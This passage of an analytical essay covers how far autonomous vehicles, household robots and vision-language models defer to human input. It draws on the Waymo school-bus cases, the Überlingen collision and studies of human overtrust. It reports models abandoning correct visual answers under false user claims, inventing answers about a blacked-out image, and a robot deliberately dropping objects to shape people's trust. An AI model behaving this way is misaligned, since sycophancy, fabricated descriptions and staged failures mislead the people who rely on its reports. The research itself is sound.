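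A vehicle that can reach safety without help has another reason not to depend on a remote person. Aurora says that if nobody answers a truck's request, the truck should carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, objects that this assumes the vehicle can get off the road without the guidance it asked for. A stopped vehicle can also cause trouble, as Waymo's cars did during the San Francisco power cut. Even when stopping is safe, being able to reach safety without help supports letting a vehicle refuse to move, but not letting it drive on against advice.

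### The case for the person

The main argument for giving a person the final decision is that a machine may have faults it can't detect. A Waymo recall is an example. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, software that Waymo released in August 2025 changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. When some cars had stopped or were stopping for a school bus, the software wrongly identified them as being in the bus's way, and they drove on to let it pass while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

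Looking at the bus again might not have helped, because the fault was in how the software interpreted the situation. Waymo's engineers found it by investigating why more cars were passing school buses. The company linked the fault to 12 traffic citations but no collisions, and updated the affected cars by 17 November 2025.

But a person can correct a machine's mistake only if they have other evidence or can interpret the same evidence better. The engineers had data from many incidents. A remote agent who looks through the car's cameras for a few seconds has much less evidence, and if glare hides the bus's lights from the camera, the agent can't see them either. A resident standing at the hob can look at the dial and feel whether the ring is warm, so they are in a better position to overrule the robot.

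The other main argument is that someone should be accountable for a decision that could hurt people, and a machine cannot be. But this does not require a person to make each decision. Waymo can be accountable for its cars whether the software or a remote agent makes the final decision. Blaming an agent for a reply made in seconds from images the company chose to send could also let the people who designed the system escape responsibility.

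A resident differs from a remote agent because the home and much of the risk are theirs. They may reasonably decide to risk ruining their own cloth or saucepan, but they have less right to order something that could start a fire in a building where other people live.

### The school bus in Austin

A case in Austin, Texas, tested the promise that a driverless car can reject bad advice. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

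At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in daylight and clear weather, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were extended, and Texas law required drivers in both directions to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

The Waymo car sent its remote assistance team the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car then overtook it and passed the bus. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, followed by the car behind it. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none crashed.

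The question combined two claims, that the vehicle was a school bus and that its signals were active. "No" could have meant that either was false, or only that the agent saw no active signals, which is weaker evidence if the view was poor. A better prompt would have included separate questions about whether the red lights were flashing and whether a stop arm was out, and would have allowed the answer "I can't tell".

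The NTSB's account leaves out what images the agent had, how long the agent looked at them, and whether they were live. Markey's office asks whether a slow connection or the lack of a US driving licence contributed. Neither seems the most likely explanation, since the agent was in Michigan and Waymo's typical delay for US centres is a fraction of a second. The agent may have misread the scene. If the images showed other cars driving past the bus, its signals could have seemed inactive.

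It is also unclear whether the car failed to detect the signals or detected them but gave more weight to the agent's answer. Suppose the car thought there was a 90% chance that the signals were active, and that agents answer "No" for 2% of buses with active signals and 95% of buses without them. After a "No", the chance of active signals falls to 16%. That large change of belief is justified, but the car could mostly believe the agent and still have good reason to wait, because a 16% chance of active signals means children could be crossing.

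Even if Waymo's system can reject advice, as the company says, that may offer little protection against a false answer about a bus's signals. In the example from Waymo's letter to Markey, a car delays taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it. The car can check a path for obstacles, but the road ahead may look clear even when the answer about the bus is false. Zoox's promise to ignore guidance that "conflicts with reality" has the same limit. Its car can only compare guidance with what its own sensors show, so if they have missed the stop arm, nothing contradicts a false "No".

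Markey's office says the case casts doubt on the companies' assurances. The case shows that a Waymo car followed at least one dangerous answer, but not how often this happens. All seven companies declined to tell Markey how often remote staff intervene.

One remedy is to let the car proceed only if its sensors and the agent both find the signals inactive. If the agent misses active signals 2% of the time, the sensors miss them 5% of the time, and their errors are independent, both would miss them 0.1% of the time. The benefit could be much smaller if both rely on the same camera. A car that asked because it was unsure might also never become sure enough to move. It could avoid this by waiting for a change it can detect, such as the stop arms folding in or the bus driving away.

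The NTSB had not published a probable cause by September 2026. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that the agency added another Austin incident, from 25 March, to the investigation.

The road safety regulator is also examining whether Waymo's software update solved the problem. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had finished updating its cars. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that schools recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, and that Waymo said it had received no school bus citations since March.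 The lack of citations is encouraging but doesn't prove that no car has passed a bus.

### The collision over Überlingen

Aviation adopted a clear rule for conflicts between a person and a machine after a collision over Überlingen, in southern Germany. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo jet were approaching each other at the same height. Both had TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and can instruct one crew to climb and the other to descend.

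A controller in Zurich, who was working alone at two workstations, noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS instructed them to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out the contradiction, but the crew followed the controller, who repeated his instruction without knowing what TCAS had advised. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

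German investigators found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, then clarified them. Pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even if a controller contradicts it, unless following it would endanger the aircraft.

The rule favors TCAS partly because it measures the other aircraft's position directly and frequently, while the controller was relying on a slower radar picture and dividing his attention between several aircraft. The rule also coordinates the crews. If both had followed TCAS, one would have climbed while the other descended, and if both had followed the controller, the Tupolev would probably have passed below a Boeing that stayed level. The aircraft collided because each crew followed a different source, so one source had to be chosen in advance.

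These reasons apply only partly to the car in Austin. The car had already stopped, so it had time to gather more evidence, and it did not need to coordinate an escape with another vehicle. TCAS's success at its narrow task also does not justify giving every onboard system priority over people. Still, in both cases a person's mistaken instruction or answer overrode a machine's safer response. The Austin violation would not have happened under a fixed rule that a remote "No" alone cannot release a car from a stop for a school bus.

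The two cases also differed in who made the final decision. At Überlingen, the pilots heard both the controller and TCAS, and chose between them. The new rule specified which instruction pilots should follow, but they still flew the aircraft. The Waymo car was empty, so the software that had asked for help also decided what to do with the answer.

A home robot can leave more of the decision to a person. If its camera still shows the hob as on, the robot can refuse to wipe it, explain why, and hand the cloth to the resident. The resident can then feel for heat and decide whether to wipe it.

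## How people treat a robot that agrees or disagrees with them

When the robot refuses to wipe the hob and hands over the cloth, the resident might ignore its warning and start wiping, or believe the warning without checking. Either could be a mistake, depending on how reliable the robot is.

### Overtrust and undertrust

Overtrust means relying on a machine more than its reliability warrants, and undertrust means relying on it less than that. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, in *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, define overtrust as underestimating the chance that a robot's recommendation is wrong, the harm that following it could cause, or both. Researchers who study how people use machines have older names for the resulting behaviour. Misuse is relying on automation so heavily that nobody steps in when it fails, and disuse is ignoring a machine that could have helped.

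In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) saw disuse when people cleared a table with a robot arm. The arm could handle every object, but inexperienced participants stopped it from moving a wine glass because they feared the glass would break.

People can follow a robot that turns out to be wrong without overtrusting it. In *Predictions and goals modulate use of partner's gaze during joint action*, people sorted coloured cubes while a humanoid robot looked towards one side or the other. For one group its gaze was right 80% of the time, and for another 50%. When the sorting was hard and the gaze was wrong, the first group made more errors than the second. They made these extra errors because they relied on the robot, which was reasonable given that its gaze was usually right.

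### The Georgia Tech evacuation

In the best-known study of overtrust, *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues report that all 26 participants followed a robot's directions during a mock fire, though it had guided half of them badly minutes earlier.

In an experiment described in Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), a robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, secretly controlled by a researcher, led each volunteer to a conference room to fill in a survey and read an article. On the way, it took some of them into the wrong room and circled twice. Once the volunteers were in the conference room, artificial smoke filled the hallway they had come through and set off an alarm. When they opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked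 doorway they had used to enter.

According to the institute, the whole study had 42 volunteers, including those in some smaller trials. In one of these trials, the robot stopped moving and an experimenter said it had broken down. In another, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit. Most people in that trial still did not leave the way they had come in, and some followed the robot's directions even though furniture blocked the room.

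The researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. One of them, Alan Wagner, says people seem to believe that such robots know more than they do. *The Development of Overtrust* proposes that people in danger may shift responsibility onto the robot. A simpler explanation for some of the behaviour is that participants would have had to go back through the hallway where the smoke was. People may also follow a robot without believing it, because they want to play along. The review *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots* cites a study in which participants followed a robot partly out of enthusiasm for being in an experiment.

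Results from other experiments are more mixed. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) had people navigate a virtual maze online with a robot guide, then choose whether to use the same robot in a second maze. Reported trust was 53% lower when the robot had performed badly, and people's choices closely matched their reported trust. However, they chose before the second maze began, with no smoke and no robot pointing the way. They also had to notice the robot's failure before it could lower their trust. In pilot runs, some people followed a robot for more than 15 minutes as it searched everywhere except where the exit was.

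In *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023), 12 of 14 people followed a real robot to a distant, unfamiliar exit when an alarm sounded. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* repeated this kind of evacuation in virtual reality, and people chose exits much as they had in the real building. So the maze result probably isn't just due to the maze being virtual.

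People who have someone else to follow are less likely to follow a robot. According to *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023), most people in a simulation followed a crowd running towards a different exit. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) cites another team's experiment in which only about 12% of evacuees followed a physical robot.

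### Contradicting what someone saw or worked out

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested people who, unlike the evacuees, had to commit to a judgement before the robot gave its own. In a simulated drone mission, participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to say which mark it had carried. A robot that had introduced itself as fallible agreed or disagreed at random. Participants could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

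When the robot disagreed, people changed their answer 58% of the time in a laboratory experiment with 135 participants and 67% in an online experiment with 423. In the laboratory, 72% of first answers were right, but only 54% of final answers were right when the robot had disagreed. Online, the share of right answers fell from 65% to 41%. A robot in the room had no more influence than one on a screen.

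Participants never learned the right answers, so they had no direct way to tell that the robot was guessing. The online group rated it as better at the task than themselves. If that had been true, changing their answers would often have been sensible. Their mistake was to rate the robot highly without having seen evidence that it was accurate. They still gave their own evidence some weight, since they were less likely to change an answer that was right or that they felt sure of.

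Students also defer to robots on schoolwork. In *Persuasion, pride and prejudice* (González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 2026), 22 secondary school students worked on a geometry problem with a robot that argued for a wrong solution. All had already produced evidence for the right one, but 14 accepted the robot's answer, three immediately and 11 after a debate. In *Sense and Sensibility* (2025), high-school students adopted a robot's answer after 117 of 139 disagreements, and whether its arguments were correct made no significant difference.

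People resist robots more on questions of values or taste. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, quotes a participant who wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." In *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?*, Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues (2025) asked 17 people which of two words better suited a set of images, chosen so that both words fitted about equally well. Participants changed their answer in about a quarter of trials when two robots both disagreed with them, but very rarely when only one did. Similarly, a resident who disagrees with a household robot and a smart speaker could take them for two separate opinions when both are relaying the same camera reading.

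People may also go along with a robot out of politeness. In a game described in *Perception is Only Real When Shared*, players could see a brick of the highest possible value, while the robot pointed to one they could not see. They took the hidden brick about 30% of the time, even though it could not be worth more. The researchers suspect that players trusted the robot too much, but accept that some may have been trying to be kind to it.

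### Contradicting what someone remembers

A disagreement about memory is harder to settle because nobody can look again at what happened. In *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) showed 176 online participants one of four videos each, filmed from the viewpoint of a fictional user at home. In the videos, a family healthcare robot says it is 4 p.m. and time for the user's medication, but the user remembers that the dose is due at 5 p.m.

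The videos varied the robot's transparency and sociability. When the user questioned the time, the more transparent robot gave a detailed explanation and showed its records, which mentioned an iPad and the family's shared account. The less transparent one only stated the time. The more sociable robot greeted the user, recalled earlier conversations, expressed empathy and gestured as it spoke.

When asked what they would do in the user's place, 113 people chose the robot's time, 53 chose the remembered time, and ten chose neither. Excluding those ten, 68% sided with the robot.

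The robot's transparency clearly affected what people thought had gone wrong. With the less transparent robot, 50% thought the user had made a mistake and 5% thought someone else had changed the robot's information. With the more transparent robot, those figures were 22% and 35%.

These explanations were closely related to people's decisions. Of those who blamed the user, 87% chose the robot's time, compared with 46% of those who blamed the robot and 34% of those who thought someone else had changed its information. Among people who sided with either the robot or the user, 63% followed the more transparent robot and 73% the less transparent one. The explanations might lead one to expect this difference, but it was not statistically significant, and a larger study would be needed to tell whether it is real. Sociability had no significant effect on decisions either, and neither feature significantly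 changed how much people trusted the robot.

Wang and colleagues see a tendency towards overtrust in these results. Their best evidence is that 16 of the 35 people who blamed the robot still followed it. The overall preference for the robot is weaker evidence, because the video did not show which time was right, and an electronic schedule may well be more reliable than memory. Participants were also judging a fictional person's memory, and might have defended their own more firmly.

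The robot's schedule is only as accurate as what someone entered, so when it says that a dose is due at 4 p.m., it may be repeating another person's claim. If the robot also said who entered the time, and when, the household could check whether that person made a mistake.

### Protesting, refusing and giving way

A robot's protest can change what people do. Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz, in *When Robots Object*, had 42 students order a small robot to knock down towers of cans, including one it had just built. The robot first objected, "But I just built the red tower", then pleaded, and finally made sobbing noises. Of the 21 students who heard it speak, eight left the tower standing. So did 11 of the 21 who read its words on a screen, with a crying emoticon in place of the sobs. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. In an earlier version of the experiment,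 about half the participants spared the tower when the robot protested, while everyone had it knocked down when the robot did not protest.

A written warning may therefore work about as well as a spoken one, but the students were responding to a plea, and nobody disputed that the robot had built the tower. A resident who is sure the hob is off has less reason to give in to a protest. If the robot sobbed about its thermal reading, it would put pressure on the resident without giving them any evidence.

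*When Robots Say No* (2025) asked people to rate robots in short written stories about unsafe orders. On a seven-point scale, average trust was 2.84 for a robot that obeyed, 6.11 for one that refused out of concern for people, and 6.20 for one that refused and offered a safer alternative. The stories presented the orders as unsafe, so readers could tell that the robot was right to refuse. Someone who believed the order was safe might trust a robot that refused much less.

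A robot that disagrees with someone and turns out to be wrong may lose trust, and an apology may do little to restore it. In *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026), people strongly preferred a robot that adapted its apology to their emotions, but in interviews they linked trust to whether the robot had done its job. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), trust after a failure depended strongly on how much people had trusted the robot beforehand, but not significantly on how many times it had failed.

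Giving way avoids an argument, but it can be sycophancy, or agreeing with a user against the evidence as if to please them. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), a study of how people evaluate sycophantic assistants, includes an instruction for the assistant to back down when challenged and to "assume the user knows better or has context you do not." A resident often has such context, but the robot can ask for it instead of assuming it exists.

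Sycophancy does not reliably increase trust. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) cites experiments in which excessive agreement lowered trust when the system was also very friendly, because people found it inauthentic or manipulative. Agreement can still mislead people. In the drone experiments, people who kept their answer after the robot agreed became about 16 percentage points more confident, even though it agreed at random. If the robot says "you're right, it's off" just to end the argument, the resident may become less careful around a hot ring.

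Most of this evidence about sycophancy comes from chatbots. *Robotic Sycophancy*, a 2026 scoping review of 23 studies, describes the forms sycophancy could take in social robots and ways to measure it. It lists the effects on people's decisions and on overtrust as open questions. A robot that agrees with a false claim may affect people differently from a chatbot that does, because the robot can also act on the claim.

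### What an answer is worth once the robot has spoken

If people tend to adopt a robot's view, their agreement is weak evidence that the robot is right. A robot that treated their agreement as independent evidence would count its own reading twice.

In the earlier hob example, a resident's independent "on" raised the chance that the hob was on from 83% to 99.5%. Suppose instead that the robot announces its reading first, and 58% of the residents who would have said "off" switch to "on", as in the laboratory drone experiment. Residents would then say "on" for about 92% of the hobs that are on and 59% of those that are off, up from 80% and 2%. The likelihood ratio would fall from 40 to about 1.6, and a resident's agreement would raise the chance from 83% to 88%. A dial is easier to read than a briefly flashed image, so the real effect may be smaller.

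A resident's answer is much better evidence if they still say "off" after hearing the reading. If people change their answers equally often whether they are right or wrong, that "off" has the same likelihood ratio as before, and the chance that the hob is on falls to 49%. If people who are right are less likely to change their answers, as in the drone experiments, that chance should fall further.

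Undertrust has the opposite effect. Suppose half the residents who would have said "on" dismiss the robot's warning without looking and say "off". Hearing "off" then lowers the chance only from 83% to 74%. The robot should give less weight to a contradiction from someone who habitually dismisses its warnings.

*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) found that people corrected a competent robot sooner than an incompetent one. The researchers suggest that people expect more of a competent robot and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. A robot with a poor record therefore should not assume that a resident's silence means agreement.

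To make these adjustments, the robot needs some idea of how much the resident trusts it. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues estimated trust from whether people stepped in as a robot arm reached for objects. The robot built trust by moving plastic bottles before it tried the wine glass, and people stepped in less than when it tried the glass first. When the researchers made failures likely, the robot sometimes dropped bottles on purpose so that people would step in before it reached for the glass. This robot couldn't speak, but one that can should say "I may drop this" instead of failing on purpose, because a staged failure gives people a false picture of what it can do.

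### How to voice a disagreement

The simplest way for the robot to get an independent answer is to ask the resident what they see, for example "Which way is the dial pointing?", before sharing its own reading. If somebody is reaching for the ring, the robot should warn them at once, even though their answer will then be less independent.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest similar measures, such as making people think before they receive an AI's recommendation, or showing it only on request. They cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overtrust in a meal-planning task. The experiment supports asking first, but it did not test a robot whose sensors contradict a person.

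Once it has the resident's answer, the robot should state what it sees, how sure it is and what would settle the matter. It might say, "My thermal camera shows the front ring at 200°C. I can't tell whether it's on or still cooling. If it's off, it should be cooler when I measure it again in five minutes." This way, the resident can dispute the conclusion without denying the temperature.

The evidence for having a robot say what it sees is partial. In the medication study, showing people the records changed what they thought had gone wrong but had no significant effect on their decisions or trust. Having the robot say what it sees may still be worthwhile, because a household that suspects a setting has changed can check it.

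Less evidence supports having the robot say how sure it is. González-Oliveras and colleagues propose that robots signal uncertainty when their information is less reliable, but they did not test this. In the drone experiments, a general admission of fallibility at the start didn't stop people from deferring to random advice. Expressing doubt about a specific reading might work better, because the resident would know when to check. Any figure the robot gives should reflect measured accuracy, not the model's raw confidence.

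*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) offers some support for giving people a way to check. It reports that, after errors in tasks where a robot gathered information, better recovery of trust correlated with showing evidence, such as a photograph of the workspace, a confidence score and a way for users to verify the result. The correlation does not establish how much each part contributes. Recovering trust is also a different aim from getting the right answer about the hob. A better test would measure whether people who are told how to settle a disagreement make the check, and whether they then reject the robot's false warnings and heed its true ones.

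*Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025) reports that people may trust an attentive robot even when it is wrong, so a robot's manner should not substitute for evidence. If a resident insists that the hob is off, the robot can be polite, but it should change its stated view only when it learns something new, such as that the resident has just checked the dial. If the resident only repeats the claim more loudly, the robot can acknowledge the disagreement and say that it still isn't sure.

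## What current models do when told something they can see is false

A robot should change its belief about the hob only when it gets new information, but a planner built on a vision-language model has no written rule requiring this. Its behaviour depends on what it learned in training. Researchers have begun to test how such models respond to false statements about things in plain view.

### A robot told the wrong colour

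The test closest to the dispute about the hob concerns a robot's own body. *MIRROR on the Wall* (Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues, 2026) tested eight vision-language models, each controlling a simulated humanoid robot whose camera could not see its body directly. The robot stood in a room with three coloured cubes and an unlabelled mirror. It had to work out its own colour from its reflection and go to the matching cube. At each step, the model received the current camera image and chose to move, turn or finish, with a limit of 100 steps. Choosing a cube at random would succeed a third of the time.

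The model's instructions normally began by describing it as a robot control agent. In one version, the researchers replaced this description with a false statement about the model's colour, such as "You are a red robot". The task description still told the model to identify its colour from the mirror.

Each model made 21 attempts with the false statement and 21 without it. The researchers counted successes and recorded whether the mirror came into view before the model chose, and whether the model ever named the mirror's true colour.

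| Model | Success without the false statement | Success with it | Mirror in view, with it | Named its true colour, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 14% | 100% | 29% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 71% | 43% | 86% | 71% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 57% | 29% | 67% | 62% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 57% | 33% | 57% | 33% |
| GPT 5.1 | 52% | 52% | 100% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43% | 33% | 100% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43% | 38% | 95% | 81% |
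| Ministral 3 14B | 10% | 24% | 100% | 76% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best of the models without the false statement, succeeding in 19 of 21 attempts, and worst with it, succeeding in 3 of 21. It succeeded 11 times in another version with no mirror, where it could only guess, so the false statement did more harm than taking the mirror away. GPT 5.1 succeeded in 11 of 21 attempts both with and without the false statement, and had the best score of the models when the statement was included. With so few attempts, its lead over Qwen 3.6 Plus could easily be luck, but Sonnet's drop is far too large for that.

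The mirror came into view in every one of Sonnet's attempts, so a failure to look doesn't explain its errors. In eight attempts it named a wrong colour before the mirror appeared, and it corrected itself in only one of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash made the same early mistake in 11 attempts and corrected it in all of them, but it reached the right cube in only seven of its 21 attempts. It ran out of steps in about six of the others and chose the wrong cube in about eight. A household robot with the same fault could correctly say that the hob is on and then wipe it anyway.

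The false sentence was in the developer's instructions, which models generally treat as more authoritative than a user's remark. A robot's developer would also normally know its colour, and a model could read "You are a red robot" as a role to play. A resident's claim about a hob might therefore have less effect. The researchers also did not test a true statement, so a model that ignored everything it was told about its colour would have done well. All eight models are older than the Claude 5 and GPT-5.6 models in some of the tests below.

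### Written descriptions that contradict a picture

In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested true statements as well as false ones. They gave ten models 5,500 questions about photographs, documents, mathematical figures and web pages. For most questions, another model wrote two short, similarly worded descriptions of the picture, one that led to the right answer even without the picture and one that led to a wrong answer. The researchers added each description to the question in turn, and also tried a random Wikipedia passage. They warned the models in the prompt that the text might be wrong.

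The test of which source a model preferred used only questions that the model answered one way from the picture alone and another way from the text alone. The model then received both, and its score was how often its answer matched the text, leaving out answers that matched neither.

On everyday photographs, Claude Haiku sided with true descriptions 87% of the time and with false ones 83% of the time, so whether a description was true made little difference. Qwen2-VL-7B sided with false descriptions more often than true ones (29% versus 13%). The scoring may partly explain this, because it required an exact match and could treat "2" and "two" as different answers.

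False descriptions cut the accuracy of LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a small open model, from 79% to 29%. GPT-4o's accuracy fell only from 78% to 71%, and Claude Sonnet's did not fall. But both did worse on mathematical figures, where GPT-4o followed the false text 49% of the time and Claude Sonnet 29%. Text also had more influence when it came before the image, so a robot's decisions could depend on whether its planner receives the transcript or the camera image first.

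These models are now old, and we can infer little about current ones from their scores. The study is still evidence about what causes the error, because nobody in the prompts claimed to believe the descriptions.

### Reasoning that bends towards the user's error

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which might keep them closer to the evidence. *Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) tested five such models on pictures of clocks, pathology images, mathematical figures and photographs used to test for racial stereotypes. The study kept only the questions that a model answered correctly on its own. A user then gave a wrong answer in one of five ways: as a flat statement, as a belief, with strong conviction, with a claim to authority, or as something other people agreed on.

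When the question came with a flat statement of the wrong answer, the models adopted that answer 58% of the time on average, compared with 45% for authority, 40% for agreement among other people, 30% for belief and 24% for conviction. Rates for the flat statement ranged from 31% for Gemini 3 Flash to 79% for GPT-5.4 Mini. Further tests with other wordings confirmed that flat statements had the most effect and authority the next most, but left the order of the weaker forms partly unsettled. This matters for a robot because people usually make flat claims about their kitchens, such as "the hob is off".

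The researchers also used a panel of language models to classify whether each chain of reasoning deferred to the user. The reasoning nearly always did so when the answer was wrong and seldom did when it was right. To test whether the reasoning produced the wrong answer, the researchers took questions on which a model had yielded to all five kinds of pressure. They replaced its reasoning with the correct reasoning it had written before the user intervened, left the user's claim in place and asked for the answer again. This corrected 79% of the wrong answers on mathematics but only 31% on pathology images.

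The difference makes sense if a mathematical answer depends on a series of steps, while an answer about a pathology image depends mostly on how the model reads the picture. Checking the hob is more like reading the pathology image. If the planner's reading of the dial changes when the resident speaks, a record of its earlier reasoning may not be enough to change it back.

The models also yielded most often on pathology images. When the user disagreed after Claude Sonnet 4.6 had answered, the model yielded in its reasoning 96% of the time. However, these were yes-or-no questions, and the five models answered only 53% to 66% of them correctly without pressure. Many of the right answers must have been lucky guesses, and a model that is guessing has good reason to accept what a user tells it. The models did even worse on clocks, where the best one read only 17 of 62 correctly, which suggests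 that a robot may also struggle to read a dial.

Testing only false claims also hides the benefit of accepting a person's claim over a sensor reading. In the invented kitchens used earlier, the camera read "on" while the resident said "off" in 77 of every 1,000 cases, and the hob was actually on in 38 of those. A planner that accepted the resident's claim 58% of the time, whether or not it was true, would treat the hob as off when it was on in 22 cases and correct a false reading in 23. A test made up of false claims would include only the 22 mistakes.

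### Rejecting a claim in words only

A model can dismiss bad evidence and still follow it. In *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough*, Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked four small open models yes-or-no questions about medical scans. Whenever a model answered correctly, a scripted user insisted on the opposite for up to ten turns. In half the conversations, the user also attached a forged prescription that listed the wrong answer as the diagnosis.

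The models abandoned 80% of their correct answers, almost always within three turns. In one conversation, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had correctly found both kidneys on a scan. It replied that the prescription did not change what the scan showed, but in the same reply changed its answer to "No". Across all four models, a model rejected the prescription while it still held the right answer in 915 conversations, and 40% of these ended with a wrong answer. The share was 77% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 11% for the newer Qwen3-VL-8B.

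The forged prescription had opposite effects on these two models. With one script, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave way 46% of the time without the forgery and 90% with it. With another, Qwen3-VL-8B's rate fell from 78% to 51% when the forgery was added. The researchers suggest that the document prompted the newer model to re-examine the scan. They cite cases where that model's first answer was wrong and the user insisted on it. The model switched to the right answer in 70% of these cases when the user attached the prescription, and in 47% when the user only argued. A resident who holds up a phone showing "hob: off" might likewise persuade one robot and prompt another to check the hob.

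### Describing a picture that is not there

A planner can also ignore its camera when nobody has made a false claim. Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, asked nine open models 1,000 questions each about photographs, but replaced every photograph with a black rectangle. They made three checks on each answer:

1. Did the black image make the model more likely to produce sentences such as "The image is completely black"? If so, they took the model to have registered it.
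2. Did the black image change the probabilities of the words in the model's answer?
3. Did the model decline to answer, or describe something anyway?

In 48% of cases, the black image passed the first two checks and the model declined to answer or described the image as blank. In 28%, it passed both checks but the model still answered as if it had a photograph. In another 19%, the model registered the black image but its answer hardly depended on it, and in 6% it did not register the image at all. Hong and Quan have withdrawn the 76% figure that an earlier version of the paper gave in place of the 28%, because that version counted many refusals as invented answers.

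Pixtral-12B registered the black image but still invented an answer in 72% of cases. The larger versions of Qwen2.5-VL and Llama 3.2 did this more often than the smaller ones, with rates rising from 26% to 40% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 34% to 48% for Llama 3.2. In Qwen3-VL, the next Qwen generation, the rate was 4% for the smaller model and 1% for the larger. Hong and Quan suspect that the rate fell because of a change in the later stages of training, but they could not separate this from other changes between the generations.

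Most of the invented answers could not have been spotted by reading them. Two people examined a sample of 25, and 20 of those answers were direct, with no hint that anything was wrong with the image. If steam covered a robot's lens, a similar planner might tell a resident that the dial points to "off" when it can't see the dial. Steam changes the image less than a black rectangle does, though, and may be harder to detect.

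Hong and Quan call this behaviour "visual sycophancy", but they use the term narrowly. Their tests included no user opinions, so a model can fail to use a signal it has registered even when there is no one to agree with.

### Why models give way

The usual explanation of sycophancy is that training rewards it. Companies train models partly on people's ratings of their answers. People tend to rate an answer higher when it agrees with them, and so do the automated raters built to imitate them. A model trained on such ratings learns to agree with users even when they are wrong.

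Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that this puts too much emphasis on the user. Models routinely revise their answers when new information appears in the conversation, which is useful when the information is good. On this view, sycophancy occurs when models revise their answers in the same way but give an unsupported claim too much weight.

One study tested two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) on multiple-choice questions, and kept the questions that each model answered correctly. It then added a claim supporting a plausible wrong answer and varied who made the claim. The same claim had much more effect when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work, than when it came from the user. Its effect also grew with the source's stated record of accuracy.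 When the user and a source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer followed the source more often than the user. However, an unsupported claim had more effect when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party.

The researchers then told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. This made little difference, which counts against the idea that models agree in order to please the reader. It does less to rule out a trained habit, because a model that had learned to agree with users' claims might do so no matter who would read the answer.

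Experiments on the weights of two small open models (the numbers a model learns in training) also link sycophancy to ordinary updating. The researchers identified 1,000 weights, out of billions, that contributed to giving in to users, and set them to zero. The models became less sycophantic and kept nearly all their other abilities, but they also responded less to reliable sources, even when those sources were right. A separate search for the weights behind updating from reliable sources found about a third of the same 1,000. Repeating the original search with fresh examples found 70% to 85% of them, so the two behaviours seem to depend on some, but not all, of the same weights.

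The same link appears when the models are compared. Claude Opus 5 adopted answers suggested by the user 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When a credible source made the suggestion, the rates were 27% and 98%. Half of the suggestions were correct, so Opus 5 was less credulous than Sonnet 5 but also more stubborn.

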